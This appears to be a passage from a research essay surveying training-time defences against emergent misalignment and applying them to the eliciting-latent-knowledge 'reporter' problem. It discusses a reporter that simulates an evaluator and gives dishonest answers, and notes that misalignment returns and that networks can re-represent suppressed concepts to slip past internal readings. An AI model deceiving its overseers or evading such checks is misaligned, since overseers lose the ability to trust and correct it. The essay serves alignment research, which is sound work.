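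Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested preventative steering on four harmful datasets with Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training data | Misaligned answers to general questions: ordinary | With steering | Harmful answers on the trained task: ordinary | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 0.1% | 51.6% | 51.3% |
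| Bad legal advice | 25.3% | 1.0% | 22.7% | 3.9% |
| Bad medical advice | 19.8% | 0.2% | 51.7% | 29.7% |
| Bad security advice | 26.3% | 1.8% | 16.8% | 6.2% |

Steering reduced general misalignment by an average of 96.6%, but on three of the datasets the model also learned much less of the task. When Kaczér and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach a smaller model school maths, steering prevented any improvement. Accuracy rose from 66% to 91% without steering, stayed at 66% with weak steering, and fell to 38% with strong steering.

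Methods that don't intervene on activations can reduce emergent misalignment about as well. Kaczér and colleagues reduced it by 94.3% by mixing 5% harmless examples into the training data, choosing examples on which misaligned models had a much higher loss than an aligned model. This barely affected how well the model learned the harmful tasks. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that stopping training early usually avoids emergent misalignment while retaining over 90% of task performance.

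Neither method transfers easily to a reporter. Early stopping requires someone to notice when the model starts to misbehave, and people can't see a reporter become dishonest about facts they can't check. Choosing examples by their loss fails because a human simulator and a direct translator have the same loss on every question that people can check. Suppression doesn't depend on a difference in loss, so it is more interesting for reporting than its results on emergent misalignment alone would suggest.

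### Controlling where a lesson is stored

Researchers can also leave the activations as they are and control which weights each example changes. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced this method in *Gradient Routing*. In the simplest version, a mask m is 1 for the activations through which an example may send updates and 0 for the others:

h ← m h + (1 − m) stop(h)

Here stop(h) has the same value as h, but gradient descent treats it as a constant. The network's output is unchanged, and only the learning differs.

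Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and reconstruct them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of those numbers and 5 to 9 to the other. A separate decoder given only the second half could reconstruct 5 to 9, but produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. In a language model, they routed the word "California" to a single activation, and related words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" became associated with it too. This effect, which they call absorption, means that researchers may not need to label every example of what they want to isolate.

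Another experiment, by Cloud and colleagues, comes closer to the problem of limited supervision. They trained a network to move to two kinds of square on a grid, called "diamond" and "ghost", and routed the two behaviours to separate modules. Removing the ghost module afterwards steered the network towards diamonds. This worked even when only 1% of the training data had labels, and it did better than training on behaviour alone. The vault's designers could try something similar with a few staged thefts that fooled the evaluator. They would train the reporter on the evaluator's wrong answers, confine those updates to one module, and delete the module afterwards. If absorption also occurred here, other tendencies to imitate the evaluator would collect in the same module.

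Later results are mixed. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) used an improved version of the method to remove knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million parameters. Restoring that knowledge took seven times as much fine-tuning as it did after a standard unlearning method. But *Memorization Sinks* (2025) found that masking gradients made a model worse in general, and that removing the isolated neurons damaged it further.

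Gilligan-Lee and colleagues project the updates instead of masking them. They argue that CAFT removes too much, because a model may have legitimate uses for the concept, and that training should only be kept from relying on it more. They first fine-tune the model normally and find the strongest pattern in how each weight matrix changed, which they write as uvᵀ. They then start again and remove this pattern from every gradient G:

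G ← G − ⟨G, uvᵀ⟩ uvᵀ

Here ⟨G, uvᵀ⟩ measures how much of the pattern uvᵀ is in G. On insecure code, this method left no misaligned answers and achieved a task score of 92.3%, a better result than either version of CAFT.

Nadaf also tried projecting gradients using directions taken from the activations, but this had no effect (26.6% misaligned, against 26.7% without it). He found that these directions were almost unrelated to those along which fine-tuning changed the weights. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues avoid this problem by taking the pattern from the weight changes, but they must assume that the unwanted concept dominates those changes. There is no obvious reason why the evaluator's beliefs would dominate the weight changes in a reporter.

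### Removing what the evaluator would believe

CAFT might be used to train the vault's reporter. The designers would find the part of the predictor's state that represents what the evaluator would believe, and project it out while training the reporter on questions whose answers people can check. The human simulator would lose its input, while the direct translator could still read the diamond's position. None of the studies above tried this on a reporter. It would work only if the designers can find the representation of the evaluator's belief and remove it without also removing the representation of the truth, and if training does not recreate it elsewhere.

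The evaluator's belief should be easier to find than the truth, because people can label it in every scene by saying what they think happened, even when a thief has fooled them. A probe trained on these labels might still detect the truth, since belief and truth usually agree, so the designers would need to include staged thefts that fooled the evaluator.

There is some evidence that language models represent beliefs in a form researchers can locate. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, gave models with 7 billion parameters short texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They swapped small parts of the activations between texts and found a "slot" that holds the colour and a "router" that selects whether the model answers with Anna's belief or with reality. The same slot also held beliefs that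 the model had to infer from what a character had seen, just as a human simulator has to infer the evaluator's beliefs.

Changing the slot affected answers about reality about as strongly as answers about belief, so projecting it out would remove the truth too. The router is a more promising target because the directions that select belief and reality are nearly perpendicular. Without the direction that selects belief, a reporter might be able to answer only about reality. But Steele and colleagues' texts state the true colour explicitly, and a predictor that has to infer a concealed theft may store that fact quite differently.

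Projecting out the belief direction would also weaken the truth direction if the two partly overlap. At a cosine similarity of 0.6, the truth direction keeps 80% of its length. At 0.95, it keeps only 31%. Nadaf's experiment may show what happens when two behaviors share a representation. The projection that removed all general misalignment also removed the bad advice the model was being trained to give, and the score for that task fell from 0.902 to 0.000. Nadaf suggests that giving reckless advice in one field may be part of the same disposition as general misalignment.

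Whether training rebuilds a suppressed concept depends partly on how long it continues. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, found 20 sparse autoencoder features that controlled misalignment in a Llama model, and penalised fine-tuning for strengthening them. For a feature that increases misalignment, the penalty was

max(0, z − z₀)²

where z is the feature's activation and z₀ its value in the original model. Misalignment fell by 93% on average across six kinds of harmful data, with little loss of task performance. But it gradually returned over further passes through the data, even under strong penalties. Ustaomeroglu and Qu traced it to other features in the same layer or earlier ones. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues saw a similar return when they projected gradients along a direction found from labelled answers. Misalignment was 0.6% after one pass and 3.3% after two.

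Optimising a network against a reading of its internals can make that reading less reliable, because the network may learn to represent the same thing differently. Checking that the original direction stays suppressed would not reveal this. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) built a steering direction into a model's weights and then fine-tuned the model. The old behaviour could return substantially, although no run reversed more than 2% of the edit. Directions may be quite stable when nothing optimises against them. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) compared three concept directions before and after reinforcement learning and found a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 for each.

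A reporter may be under less pressure to rebuild the suppressed concept. Drake and Eberstadt found that moving towards the misaligned character lowered the loss on insecure code at the start of training, but barely changed the loss of a fully fine-tuned model that had learned the task another way. Similarly, if the labels are correct, simulating the evaluator would not lower the loss of a reporter that has become a direct translator. If the evaluator makes predictable mistakes, simulating it still lowers the loss, so the pressure to rebuild the concept remains.

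The danger is greatest before the reporter has learned to translate. The predictor still has to forecast the footage, so a reporter with enough computation of its own could use that forecast to recompute what a person watching would believe. To prevent this, the designers would also have to hide the footage and any activations from which the reporter could reconstruct it, but the direct translator may need some of those activations.

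A reporter built from a language model has also already been trained extensively to predict what people would say. Like the reporter that starts with weights of (0, 1), it might go back to simulating people as soon as the designers stopped the projection. They could leave the projection on permanently, but then the reporter could no longer describe what a guard believes.
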